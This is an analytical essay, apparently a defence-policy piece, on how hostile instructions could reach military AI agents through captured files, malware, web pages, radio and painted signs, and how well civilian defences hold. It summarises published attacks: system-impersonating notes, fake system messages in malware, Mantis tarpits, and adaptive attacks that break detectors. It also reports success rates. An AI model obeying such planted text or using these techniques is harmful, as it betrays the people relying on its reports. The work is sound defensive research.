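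Planting a line for an agent to read also takes much less work than Mincemeat, which required a corpse, a submarine and months of preparation. An army that expects to lose a command post can add the same line to every document in the building. Repetition was dangerous for earlier deceivers, and the writer of the 1956 letter himself noted that two bags lost in such similar circumstances might look suspicious. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks won't notice that it has seen the line before, although a person reading its logs might.

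Discovery hurts the attacker more, however, when the planted text is addressed to a machine. A forged diary that convinces no one may still make an analyst hesitate over genuine papers. An instruction to a machine has no innocent explanation, and whoever finds it learns that the enemy expects software to read the papers and, from the wording, what he wants that software to do. If the instruction asks for a drone over an empty valley, the officer will start to wonder whether the enemy is hiding something in the next one.

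Compared with the British in 1943, an attacker is probably at the greatest disadvantage in getting feedback. If the agent runs on a closed network, he may never learn whether it read the planted page, ignored it or raised an alarm. How much this hurts him depends on what he asked for. He can see a drone over the valley from the ground, and he can tell that stolen files have arrived if they reach a machine he controls. But if he wanted the agent to play down one sector of the front in a commander's summary, he can observe only the commander's later behaviour, which may have had other causes.

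An attacker can rehearse, whereas Belgrave could not test his ruse on Kress beforehand. The models on GenAI.mil come from companies that sell similar ones to the public, so an attacker can try thousands of wordings on those before planting one in a document. He still won't know the standing instructions, the tools or any filters that the army has added, and a wording that works on the commercial product may fail on the military one. Because the attack takes so little effort, even a poor chance of success may be reason enough to try.

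### What armies say they will do

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls deceiving an opponent's AI "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises Chinese military writing on the subject, which divides the enemy's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, argued that the most reliable approach is to attack all three at once.

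Attacks on data include feeding junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's systems, and fitting vehicles with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and engine vibration signatures. Attacks on algorithms use "logic tricks and crafted inputs" to confuse a model or send it on fruitless searches. The PLA would attack computing power by striking data centres and communication links, or by flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise until the enemy's computers were too overloaded to be useful.

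The PLA has practised some of this. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force fired on what it took for the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it. Many of the targets were decoy guns and simulated troop signatures. Firing revealed Blue's positions, and it had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. The Red commander said afterwards that the decoys had fooled Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting. They might have fooled human gunners too, and the published account gives no way to tell whether the AI made a difference. The exercise did meet the old requirement of having forces ready to exploit the mistake, since Red's real guns were waiting for Blue to fire.

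All of this concerns decoys, noise, data poisoning and adversarial examples rather than prompt injection. Defense One's account mentions prompt injection only once, in describing software that the Chinese company Tencent sells to protect language models. "Crafted inputs" could be stretched to cover instructions written for a language model, and a 2024 study by PLA researchers lists "adversarial attacks" among its techniques, but neither phrase shows that anyone in the PLA has planned a prompt injection attack. The Chinese writing does show that a major army regards its opponent's AI as something to deceive and trains its troops accordingly. Such an army would probably be willing to plant instructions for a language model in its documents.

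Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes a similar argument in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data its adversaries use to train military AI, so that an enemy drone, for example, might fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti considers a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme the most effective route, though also the hardest and riskiest. He also suggests small distortions that build up over time, and hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only under certain conditions. He writes in a personal capacity, as part of a legal argument about covert action, and does not discuss prompt injection.

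Conti rejects the claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification" and expects only a statistical increase in errors. He also warns that the United States is especially vulnerable to poisoning because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Poisoning of this kind requires access to a training programme months or years before a battle. An enemy who could never recruit an engineer might still be able to plant an instruction in a document.

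### Mantis

Computer-security researchers Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, 2024) built Mantis, a tool that uses planted instructions against AI agents that attack networks. It protects a computer whose owner doesn't know its weaknesses or which model the attacker is using. The attacking agent starts with only the computer's address. To find a way in, it has to send requests and read replies that the defender writes.

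Mantis sets up decoy services next to the real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web page with a login form that looks vulnerable to SQL injection. Pasquini and colleagues chose these because they are common in hacking competitions, and language models learn about hacking partly from the published solutions. A decoy sends its planted instruction only after an agent has exploited it, so Mantis is unlikely to attack an innocent visitor. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer just after making progress. Formatting codes hide the instruction from a person viewing the same reply in a terminal or browser.

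Planted commands worked better when they were worded as the next step of the agent's own attack than when they used the familiar tactic of telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The forgers of 1917 similarly gave the enemy something that fitted what he was already looking for.

Mantis can get an agent that follows its planted text to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Agents often refused when the text contained an obviously malicious command, so Mantis has them download and run the command without seeing it. Mantis can also trap the agent in a "tarpit", a fake file system with endless nested folders whose names suggest passwords and backups. Agents that entered it kept going deeper and never turned back, whereas a human attacker would soon have seen that the search was futile. Each listing can contain thousands of folders, which increases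 the attacker's bill for using the model.

Pasquini and colleagues count a win for the defender only if the attack fails and the sabotage succeeds. They report that Mantis was more than 95% effective in simulated attacks by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers ran these tests themselves in isolated environments, on models that are now about two years old. The figure is weak evidence of how a current model, or one that a military programme had hardened, would behave.

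Mantis also overcomes the lack of feedback on whether an injection has worked. When a hijacked agent runs the planted command, its machine connects to one the defender is watching, so the defender knows at once. This is quicker than anything the British had in 1943, but it depends on the agent being able to reach the defender's machine. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can prevent the takeover by running his agent in a sealed environment. The tarpit would still hold the agent, because it works through replies the agent has to read to attack at all. A defender could set the same trap for the US Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agent.

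## How hostile text and images reach a military agent

Mantis sends its planted text directly to the attacking agent, which receives the characters exactly as the defender typed them. Most enemy material reaches a military agent only after someone has scanned, photographed, transcribed or translated it, and each of these steps can garble or remove an injected instruction. An adversary must therefore control something the agent will read and use wording that survives the conversion.

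### Captured papers, phones and drives

Enemy staff control the contents of a box of papers until a unit seizes it. A page can then enter a model in two ways. Text recognition software can turn a scan of the page into characters, which a translation program may put into English. The model can also take the page as an image. An encoder then cuts the image into patches and turns them into numbers, which the model processes alongside the officer's words.

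An instruction in ordinary type should survive both scanning and translation. An order to software written in Russian is still the same order in English. White text of the kind Bargury used leaves nothing on a printed page for a scanner to find. On paper, the best place to hide an instruction is probably deep in a long document, such as on page 340 of a supply ledger, where no officer is likely to read it.

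Phones and drives suit the attacker better than paper documents. Extraction software generally copies the characters stored in a file whatever their colour or size, along with file names and document properties, so white text that would be invisible in print can reach the model intact. A seized drive may also hold far more than a unit's linguists can read, which is the reason to give it to an agent. The attacker needs to know little more than that software will read the drive, though guessing the agent's task helps.

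A drive may hold malicious software, and an army also collects malware from its own computers after a break-in. Analysts increasingly use language models to help reverse-engineer such programs. A decompiler turns the program into readable code and leaves any sentence stored inside unchanged. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), some analysts also let the model run commands on their machines.

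In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a malware sample, which its author had named Skynet, to VirusTotal, a public site that scans suspicious files. The sample contained a passage in plain English that told any AI reading the code to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the sample to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The program looked half-finished, and it printed the stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere.

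A more serious example appeared a year later in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), which describes malware for Apple computers that steals browser data and the user's stored passwords. The company links it with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures. They imitate the markers that analysis software puts around a sample, so that a model might mistake them for messages from its own system and stop the analysis. Stopping the analysis is a more modest goal than Skynet's, and probably a better one, because an analysis that ends in an error looks like an ordinary fault.

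SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and reports no test of whether the messages work. Even so, a group with apparent ties to a state has written text for AI analysts and put it in working malware, which is stronger evidence of intent than anything in the Chinese military writing on deceiving AI.

### Open-source feeds

Anyone can publish a web page, and GenAI.mil's first model already grounded its answers in Google Search. Software that fetches a page usually reduces it to text, often keeping passages that the page's formatting hides from human visitors. Greshake and colleagues used such hidden text in their attack on the Bing assistant.

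The attacker has to get the agent to open his page, so he must guess what it will search for and compete with other pages on the subject. This may be easy on a narrow subject, since few pages discuss a particular bridge or the supply problems of one brigade. On social media he needs only an account that looks local, because an agent monitoring a district will read whatever people there seem to post. Unlike captured papers, a web page can also give him some feedback. If the agent fetches the page directly, his server records the visit, but not what the agent did next.

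Other feeds consist mostly of numbers. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to prevent collisions. Shore and satellite receivers collect the signals, and databases combine them into tracks. In 2021 the analyst Bjorn Bergman found false tracks of Swedish navy ships near Karlskrona and searched a global database for others with the same pattern. According to SkyTruth's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021), nearly 100 American and European naval vessels had track segments that matched the pattern. The analysts confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries and suspected many more.

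The false tracks put some warships in disputed waters or near other countries' naval bases. Bergman told Alabama Public Radio (2021) that the tracks focused on the waters off Russian-occupied Crimea, and that someone had taken trouble to make the routes plausible. Engadget reported that the false data had all come through shore receivers, while satellites showed the ships' real positions. Analysts thought a single culprit was likely and suspected Russia, but nobody has proved it.

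This was false content and contained no instruction. An agent told to warn of warships approaching Crimea would have reported the data correctly and still raised a false alarm. The attacker only needed to know how to get an invented position into the feed, and didn't need to know anything about the software receiving it. An injected instruction would be harder to fit in, since AIS allows only 20 characters each for a ship's name and destination, though it also carries longer free-text safety messages.

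### Intercepted messages and audio

An enemy who knows the other side is intercepting his communications can choose what it receives. Intercepted emails and chat messages reach the agent with their characters intact, much like the files on a seized phone. Speech usually goes through transcription software, and perhaps translation, before a language model reads it. To inject an instruction by voice, an enemy radio operator would have to say it clearly over a noisy channel, where anyone listening, including people on his own side, would hear it too. He would also have to know which of his links the other side can intercept and decrypt.

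Some newer models process sound directly, without a transcript, so an attacker might be able to hide an instruction in changes to the recording that people don't notice. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 demonstration by Bagdasaryan and others that instructions embedded in images and audio can get past defences that check only text. This route has the least evidence of all, and a hidden signal would still have to survive the compression and static of a military radio.

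### Signs in front of a camera

Anyone who controls the ground under a drone can control what its camera sees. But a sign can only give the drone orders if the drone uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Simpler vision software, such as a detector that only draws and labels boxes around vehicles, may mistake a barn for a launcher, but it can't follow instructions painted on the barn.

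*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for designing signs that such models obey. A language model helps compile a dictionary of candidate wordings. The program then samples combinations of wording and colours, tests them on a set of pictures of the scene, keeps the most successful and samples more like those. Each sign has to work across many pictures because an attacker can't know exactly which frame the camera will take.

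The signs were tested on three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing chose between an empty roof and a crowded one with a sign on it. In the second, a car waited while pedestrians crossed in front of it. In the third, a police drone searched for a missing patrol car, and the attacker put a sign on top of a decoy. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer on pictures the program had not used to design the sign.

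| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, made many of these mistakes even when no sign was present, so its 51% on the driving task is a rise of only 18 points.

The team also printed the signs and tested them on a small robot vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. The correct order was to stop. GPT-4o gave the order to proceed for 4% of the camera's photographs with no sign, about 88% with the sign on the obstacle, and about 93% with the sign beside the route. InternVL's rates were 17%, 54% and 42%, in the same order. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle might hit something, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move.

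Designing such a sign takes some care. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked on GPT-4o about a quarter of the time, and tuning the colours raised this to 73%. Signs with good colours but badly chosen words worked 6% of the time. Burbano and colleagues also assume that the attacker can query the model and knows its standing instructions. They say product documents often disclose these instructions, though an army is less likely to publish them.

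*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't know what the user has asked and can't experiment on the deployed system. The attacker picks wordings in advance that models can easily read, and uses a public vision model to estimate which part of the scene will get the most attention. Knowing the agent's name helps, because the researchers found that models are more likely to follow a sign that matches the identity they have been given. The researchers named all their agents Nova.

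On a real ground vehicle, the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation trials, depending on which of six models controlled it. Success depended heavily on the camera's view of the sign. The rates fell from 81% to 99% at one metre to between 5% and 36% at five metres. They were between 3% and 31% when the sign was viewed from 60 degrees to one side, and between 25% and 55% on rough grass, where the camera shook. Darkness made much less difference. All of these figures may be somewhat too high, because Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the output, so a model that mentioned the sign and refused to obey it could count as hijacked.

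A military drone is usually much further away than five metres. With the same lens, lettering that a camera can read from 3 metres would have to be 100 times as tall to be read from 300 metres. Zoom lenses greatly reduce the size needed, and a field or a warehouse roof has room for large letters, but none of these experiments tested zoom lenses or lettering on that scale.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested which kinds of written message work as attacks. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a model to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. A paper note on the table carried either one of 20 attack messages or a harmless greeting. Across 5,670 trials, in which no arm moved, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL, while the greeting never had any effect.

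Success rates varied widely between notes. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while those that claimed to come from the system, the operator or a safety authority worked between 57% and 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. When the robot's command spelled out the sorting rule, the overall success rate against Gemini rose from 21% to 41%, apparently because there was then a rule for the note to replace.

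The models had read the note and deferred to it, and their stated reasoning mentioned it in 99.9% of the successful attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to the model attending less to text in the scene, and they warn that a more prominent sign might remove this advantage. Every attack failed when they covered all the text in the photographs before showing them to the model.

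### Why an agent can't ignore every sign

Covering the text worked because sorting fruit doesn't require reading, but the researchers acknowledge that many other tasks do. A ground robot that ignores all writing will drive past a sign marking a minefield, and a drone that ignores it will miss a word painted on a roof to show from the air that civilians are sheltering inside.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can follow true warnings and ignore misleading text. They gave seven models pictures to edit or household objects to move, and added text to each scene. Some of the text was worth following, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use. The rest was meant to redirect the agent or make it do something harmful. They counted an agent as following the text if its plan matched the text more closely than the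 user's request.

Most models were bad at telling helpful messages from misleading ones. In a comparison without any defence, GPT-4o followed 65% of the helpful messages and 8% of the misleading ones. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading messages, but it also followed under 4% of the helpful ones. It could read the text but left it out of its plans. A filter that removed all embedded instructions stopped every misleading message to a GPT-4o image editor, but it also stopped every helpful one.

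In a demonstration with a real robot arm, GPT-4o moved a toy despite a handwritten note warning that its paint was wet. In edited street scenes, an unprotected model drove past a road-closed sign but followed a billboard's instruction to turn right. Chang and colleagues present these as single cases and give no rates.

One proposal splits the work into three model calls. The first lists all the text in the scene, the second judges whether each piece is helpful or misleading, and the third makes the plan. With this arrangement, GPT-4o followed 99% of the helpful messages and under 1% of the misleading ones. DeepSeek, the weakest model, still followed only 38% of the helpful ones.

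These results may not carry over to war. The misleading messages in the experiment were mostly irrelevant to the task or plainly harmful, so a careful reader could pick them out. An enemy who wants to keep a robot out of an unmined field can put up a standard minefield sign, worded exactly like a real one. Judging that sign correctly would require knowing whether the field is mined. If the judging step accepts the sign, the agent is designed to follow it instead of the user's instruction. The sign is then false content, like the forged diary among the captured papers.

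### Reasons to doubt the attack would arrive

Many military systems have no connection to the internet, but hostile text and images can still reach them on papers and drives that the unit itself carries inside. A closed network does protect against hostile web pages if the agent can't search the web, and it deprives the attacker of feedback.

The attacker also may not know which model he is facing, which matters a great deal for attacks that depend on tiny changes to an image. Chang and colleagues tuned such changes to one Qwen model and hijacked it up to 94% of the time, but the same images almost never worked on GPT-4o and worked at most 14% of the time on InternVL. Attacks written in plain words transfer better between models. In the fruit experiment, one note that posed as an order from the operator succeeded about 80% of the time on average across three models from different companies.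 However, none of the four experiments used a model released in 2026, and GPT-5's tendency to ignore signs suggests that a newer model can behave very differently from GPT-4o.

Converting an image defends well against hidden signals but poorly against visible text. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate of the tuned images from 94% to under 4%, or to 8% when the attacker had prepared for it. Printed words still worked on paper, in bad light and with a moving camera. Copying text out of a picture can even help the attacker. Chang and colleagues found that a message falsely saying the task was complete remained a threat after transcription, because it then worked as an ordinary text injection on the next step.

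The sceptic's case is strongest for signs, because people can read them too. In Ling and colleagues' experiments, volunteers found the writing hard to read at five metres, where the attack also mostly failed. A sign large enough for a drone's model to read will therefore usually be legible to anyone watching the video. Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could write the sign in a language bystanders don't know, and they show examples in Chinese and Spanish that still misled GPT-4o. They also suggest using a screen that shows the message briefly and then goes blank. Either might fool a passer-by, but a drone crew that sees unexplained writing on a roof can have it translated. Human review offers no protection when nobody is watching, as when a drone has lost its link or an agent is sorting thousands of hours of recorded video.

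On this evidence, seized files and malware are the most likely routes for hostile text to reach a military agent. The text arrives unaltered, there is too much of it for people to read first, and malware authors have already begun to try prompt injection. Web pages are the next most likely route if the agent can search the web. Signs can clearly redirect a model at close range, but it is unknown whether they would work from the distance and angle of a military drone.

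### A trial that could settle it

No armed force appears to have published a test of these routes on equipment it uses. An armed force could run a convincing test during an ordinary exercise. A red team would prepare papers, phones, web pages and ground signs without being told which model the unit uses or what standing instructions and tools the model has. The unit would then collect and process everything with its usual scanners, translation software and cameras, at its usual distances.

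Each planted item would need a clean copy, identical except that it lacks the injected instruction, because a model may make the attacker's choice anyway, as InternVL often did with no sign present. Observers would record whether the injected text survived conversion, whether the agent proposed an action that it didn't propose for the clean copy, and whether anyone noticed. Only such an action should count as a hijacking, not the mere appearance of a word in the output. The material should also include true warnings, so that an agent can't pass by ignoring everything.

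A red team with no inside knowledge could show that a route is open with a few successes, but showing that it is closed takes many more trials. If the true chance of a hijacking is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so 300 attempts without a hijacking would still be compatible with a rate of 1%. At that rate, an enemy who planted an instruction in 1,000 documents could expect about ten successes. The formula also requires independent attempts, and 300 copies of the same sentence read by the same model are closer to one attempt than to 300. The red team would therefore need many different wordings. The army would also have to repeat the trial whenever it changed the model, and Hegseth's memorandum would make such changes frequent.

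## Whether civilian defences hold against a military adversary

An injected instruction that reaches the model intact may still fail, because developers put filters in front of models and train the models to ignore such text. They built these defences for civilian products such as email assistants, browsers and coding tools. An army that buys the same models gets some of the same protection, but the defences rest on assumptions about attackers that may not hold in war.

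### Defences in the model and around its input

A developer can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's standing instructions first, the user's request second, and no authority given to text from a document. The model practises on documents with planted commands and is rewarded for continuing the user's task. Given the captured papers, a well-trained model would report the order to move at dawn without using the drone tool. Google DeepMind (2025) hardened Gemini 2.5 in roughly this way. In an email test that SecurityWeek describes, an automated attack that keeps refining its most promising wordings succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind warned that "no model is completely immune" and said it aimed to make attacks harder and costlier.

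The software around a model can also mark which text to trust. Microsoft does this with a method called spotlighting, which sets untrusted input apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method, the prompt sandwich, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads the request last.

Detectors are separate, usually small models that read a document before the agent does and estimate how likely it is to contain an injected instruction. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software blocks the document or raises a warning. Simpler filters reject text that looks like gibberish, which some automated attacks produce, or reword the document to break up a carefully tuned string.

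A check called MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the material rather than the user's request presumably prompted it, and MELON raises an alarm.

### When the attacker adapts

Most of these methods did well in their inventors' tests, which generally used a fixed list of attack texts. As *AutoPI* (2026) puts it, such a list measures robustness to a frozen distribution of attacks, and an enemy who can rewrite his text has no reason to limit himself to those attacks.

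Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tuned attacks separately against each of eight defences. Their main algorithm swapped tokens in the planted text and kept the swaps that made the hijacked reply more probable. When the defence was a detector, the swaps also had to make the text less likely to be flagged. Every defence failed in more than half of the test cases. One detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but it caught only 1% of the tuned ones against one agent and 10% against the other. The agents ran on small open models, and the attackers had access to the internals of both the model and the defence, so the experiment is better evidence about the defences than about today's leading models.

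Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere did the same on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and the rest against users who try to get a model to break its safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

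Against spotlighting and the prompt sandwich, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to the defence succeeded over 95% of the time. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and could write text that had no harmful effect while the agent was only summarising.

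In the main automated attack, a language model proposed wordings, received a score for each, and produced variations on the best. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 people. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the user's task required, so a detector could have caught them only by also flagging many innocent documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. The researchers wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, ongoing reports of the detector's confidence, neither of which an enemy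 clerk would have.

*AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar test of five defences that had held almost perfectly against fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Four did not hold against adaptive attacks. The exception, Progent, restricts the system around the model and does not depend on the model's judgement.

### Success rates for recent models

One large public test was run on Gray Swan Arena, a platform where people compete to break AI models, with support from government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and from several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. The success rate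 ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 0.5% average understates how vulnerable Opus 4.5 was, because participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios they tried on it. Successful attacks on every model also kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. But unlike an enemy, participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

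The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that an adversary who doesn't know which model a military uses should develop attacks on the most resistant model they can buy.

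Newer models do better, though unevenly. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, includes results on 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan contest, chosen because they worked on many models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and 15 attempts gave the attacker a 2.0% chance. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 15-attempt rate was barely lower than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's average failure rate as 3.77% for indirect attacks and about 0.05% for direct ones.

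The most encouraging result comes from web browsing. Professional attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and 3.70% of their attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic switched on "auto mode", which combines a detector for incoming text with a second one that blocks dangerous tool calls. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reflects this second result. Anthropic achieved it with the model and its safeguards together, inside its own product, so an army that installs only the model wouldn't get the same result.

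A more capable model does not always resist prompt injection better. Without safeguards, Anthropic's Mythos 5 resisted attacks on coding tasks slightly better than Opus 5 did, but it failed in 29.7% of the browser attempts. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models over 41,824 runs, also found that greater capability did not by itself make an agent robust. Hegseth's claim that frontier models are becoming "more robust every day" is therefore true of some new models and some tasks. An army that replaces its model within 30 days of a new one's public release could end up with a model that is less resistant to attacks on its intended task.

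Stronger models also make stronger attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set 16 AI agents to work in pairs on each of 100 scenarios. The agents proposed wordings, tested them on the target, compared scores and shared notes, with a combined limit of 320 tests. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the target resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios for 150 tests and in 66% for all 320. Against weaker Gemini models, it resisted in every scenario for 150 tests. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, resisted Argon in only 1% to 5% of scenarios. The tests ran without Google's additional safeguards, so a finished product might do better.

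Kurakin and colleagues gave the attackers in this experiment harmless goals, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutor to record someone's heart rate. A model may refuse to steal a password because theft is plainly harmful, even if it can't tell the user's instructions from a document's. Such refusals won't protect the unit with the captured papers, because a drone flight over a valley is an ordinary request, and the officer has more or less invited one by asking for a look at anything urgent. Published attack success rates for plainly harmful goals may therefore understate the danger to a military agent.

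### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.5%, the competition's rate against Opus 4.5, and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. The chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt. Reducing *p* to 0.2% only delays this to the 347th attempt.

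Real attempts are not independent, and the table shows how much this matters by comparing the formula with measurements from Anthropic's card and two older sets of results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a set of especially strong attacks, so the rate for one attempt is well above 0.5%. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen.

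| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

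The formula's estimates are too high in every row, mostly because some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 on screen control, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about once in every 13 attempts at that scenario, and never in 200 attempts at each of the other 13. An average rate spreads those successes over tasks where the attacker had little or no chance.

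Repeating the same wording also lowers the chance that any attempt succeeds, because a sentence that fails on a model once will probably fail again. An attack that has worked will probably keep working, though, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. An army that uses one model everywhere could therefore go months without an incident and then have a single sentence hijack agents in a dozen headquarters.

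Attackers benefit from learning as they go. In the experiment with Argon, attacks succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within the first 150 tests. At that rate, about 74% of the scenarios would have remained unbroken after 320 tests, but only 66% did. With 100 scenarios, part of the gap may be chance, though it is consistent with the attacking agents sharing their discoveries and building on them. The formula therefore exaggerates the threat from an enemy who keeps repeating the same attack, and can understate the threat if the enemy learns between attempts.

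### What civilian practice assumes

A software company can tolerate a small failure rate because of the conditions in which people use its products. Several of those conditions are absent when an agent's job is to read enemy material on a disconnected network that security officials have accredited (approved for use in a particular configuration).

Hostile text is rare in civilian life. To use invented figures, if one email in 100,000 carries an attack and one attack in 200 works, an assistant will be hijacked about once in 20 million emails. But enemy staff wrote every page in a box of captured papers, and they can put an injected instruction in as many as they like. If they do so in one page out of 100, the same assistant will be hijacked about once in 20,000 pages, and a single seized drive may hold more than that. A defence that is adequate in an office can therefore be poor in an intelligence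 unit.

Civilian software can also refuse anything suspicious. An email assistant that discards a strange message usually does its owner little harm, but intelligence officers can't discard enemy documents so readily, because the strangest page may be the most valuable. Some standard defences would remove evidence. Google, for example, removes suspicious web addresses before Gemini's users see them, but an analyst with a seized phone may want those addresses. A detector trained on office documents might mistake the commands in captured orders for attacks. INFUSE found that filters designed for chat worked poorly on text planted in an agent's surroundings.

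A filter that withholds suspicious pages gives the enemy a new way to keep genuine documents from the unit. He can add an obvious injected instruction to a genuine document, and the filter will withhold it as designed.

Civilian developers also expect to see new attacks and fix them quickly. Google says its own testers and outside researchers continuously search for new methods so that defences are ready before attackers use them. The developer cannot see attacks or failures on a disconnected classified network, and the army may not be allowed to send it the documents involved. A fix made for the public product reaches the network only after someone has approved it and carried it in. Until then, the enemy may know better than the unit which attacks still work on its older copy, because he can read public reports of the repaired flaw. Hegseth's plan to waive approvals and update models within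 30 days would shorten this delay but not eliminate it. The problem is smaller on an unclassified platform such as GenAI.mil, provided that its suppliers can monitor attacks on it.

Fear of prosecution gives civilian systems some protection, although it may do little to deter criminals in countries that won't extradite them. It doesn't deter enemy soldiers, whose job includes deceiving the other side. Expense also deters a military adversary less. Google DeepMind's aim of making attacks more expensive makes sense against thieves, who give up when an attack costs more than it earns, but a state can run thousands of attacking agents for months if it expects to save an artillery battery.

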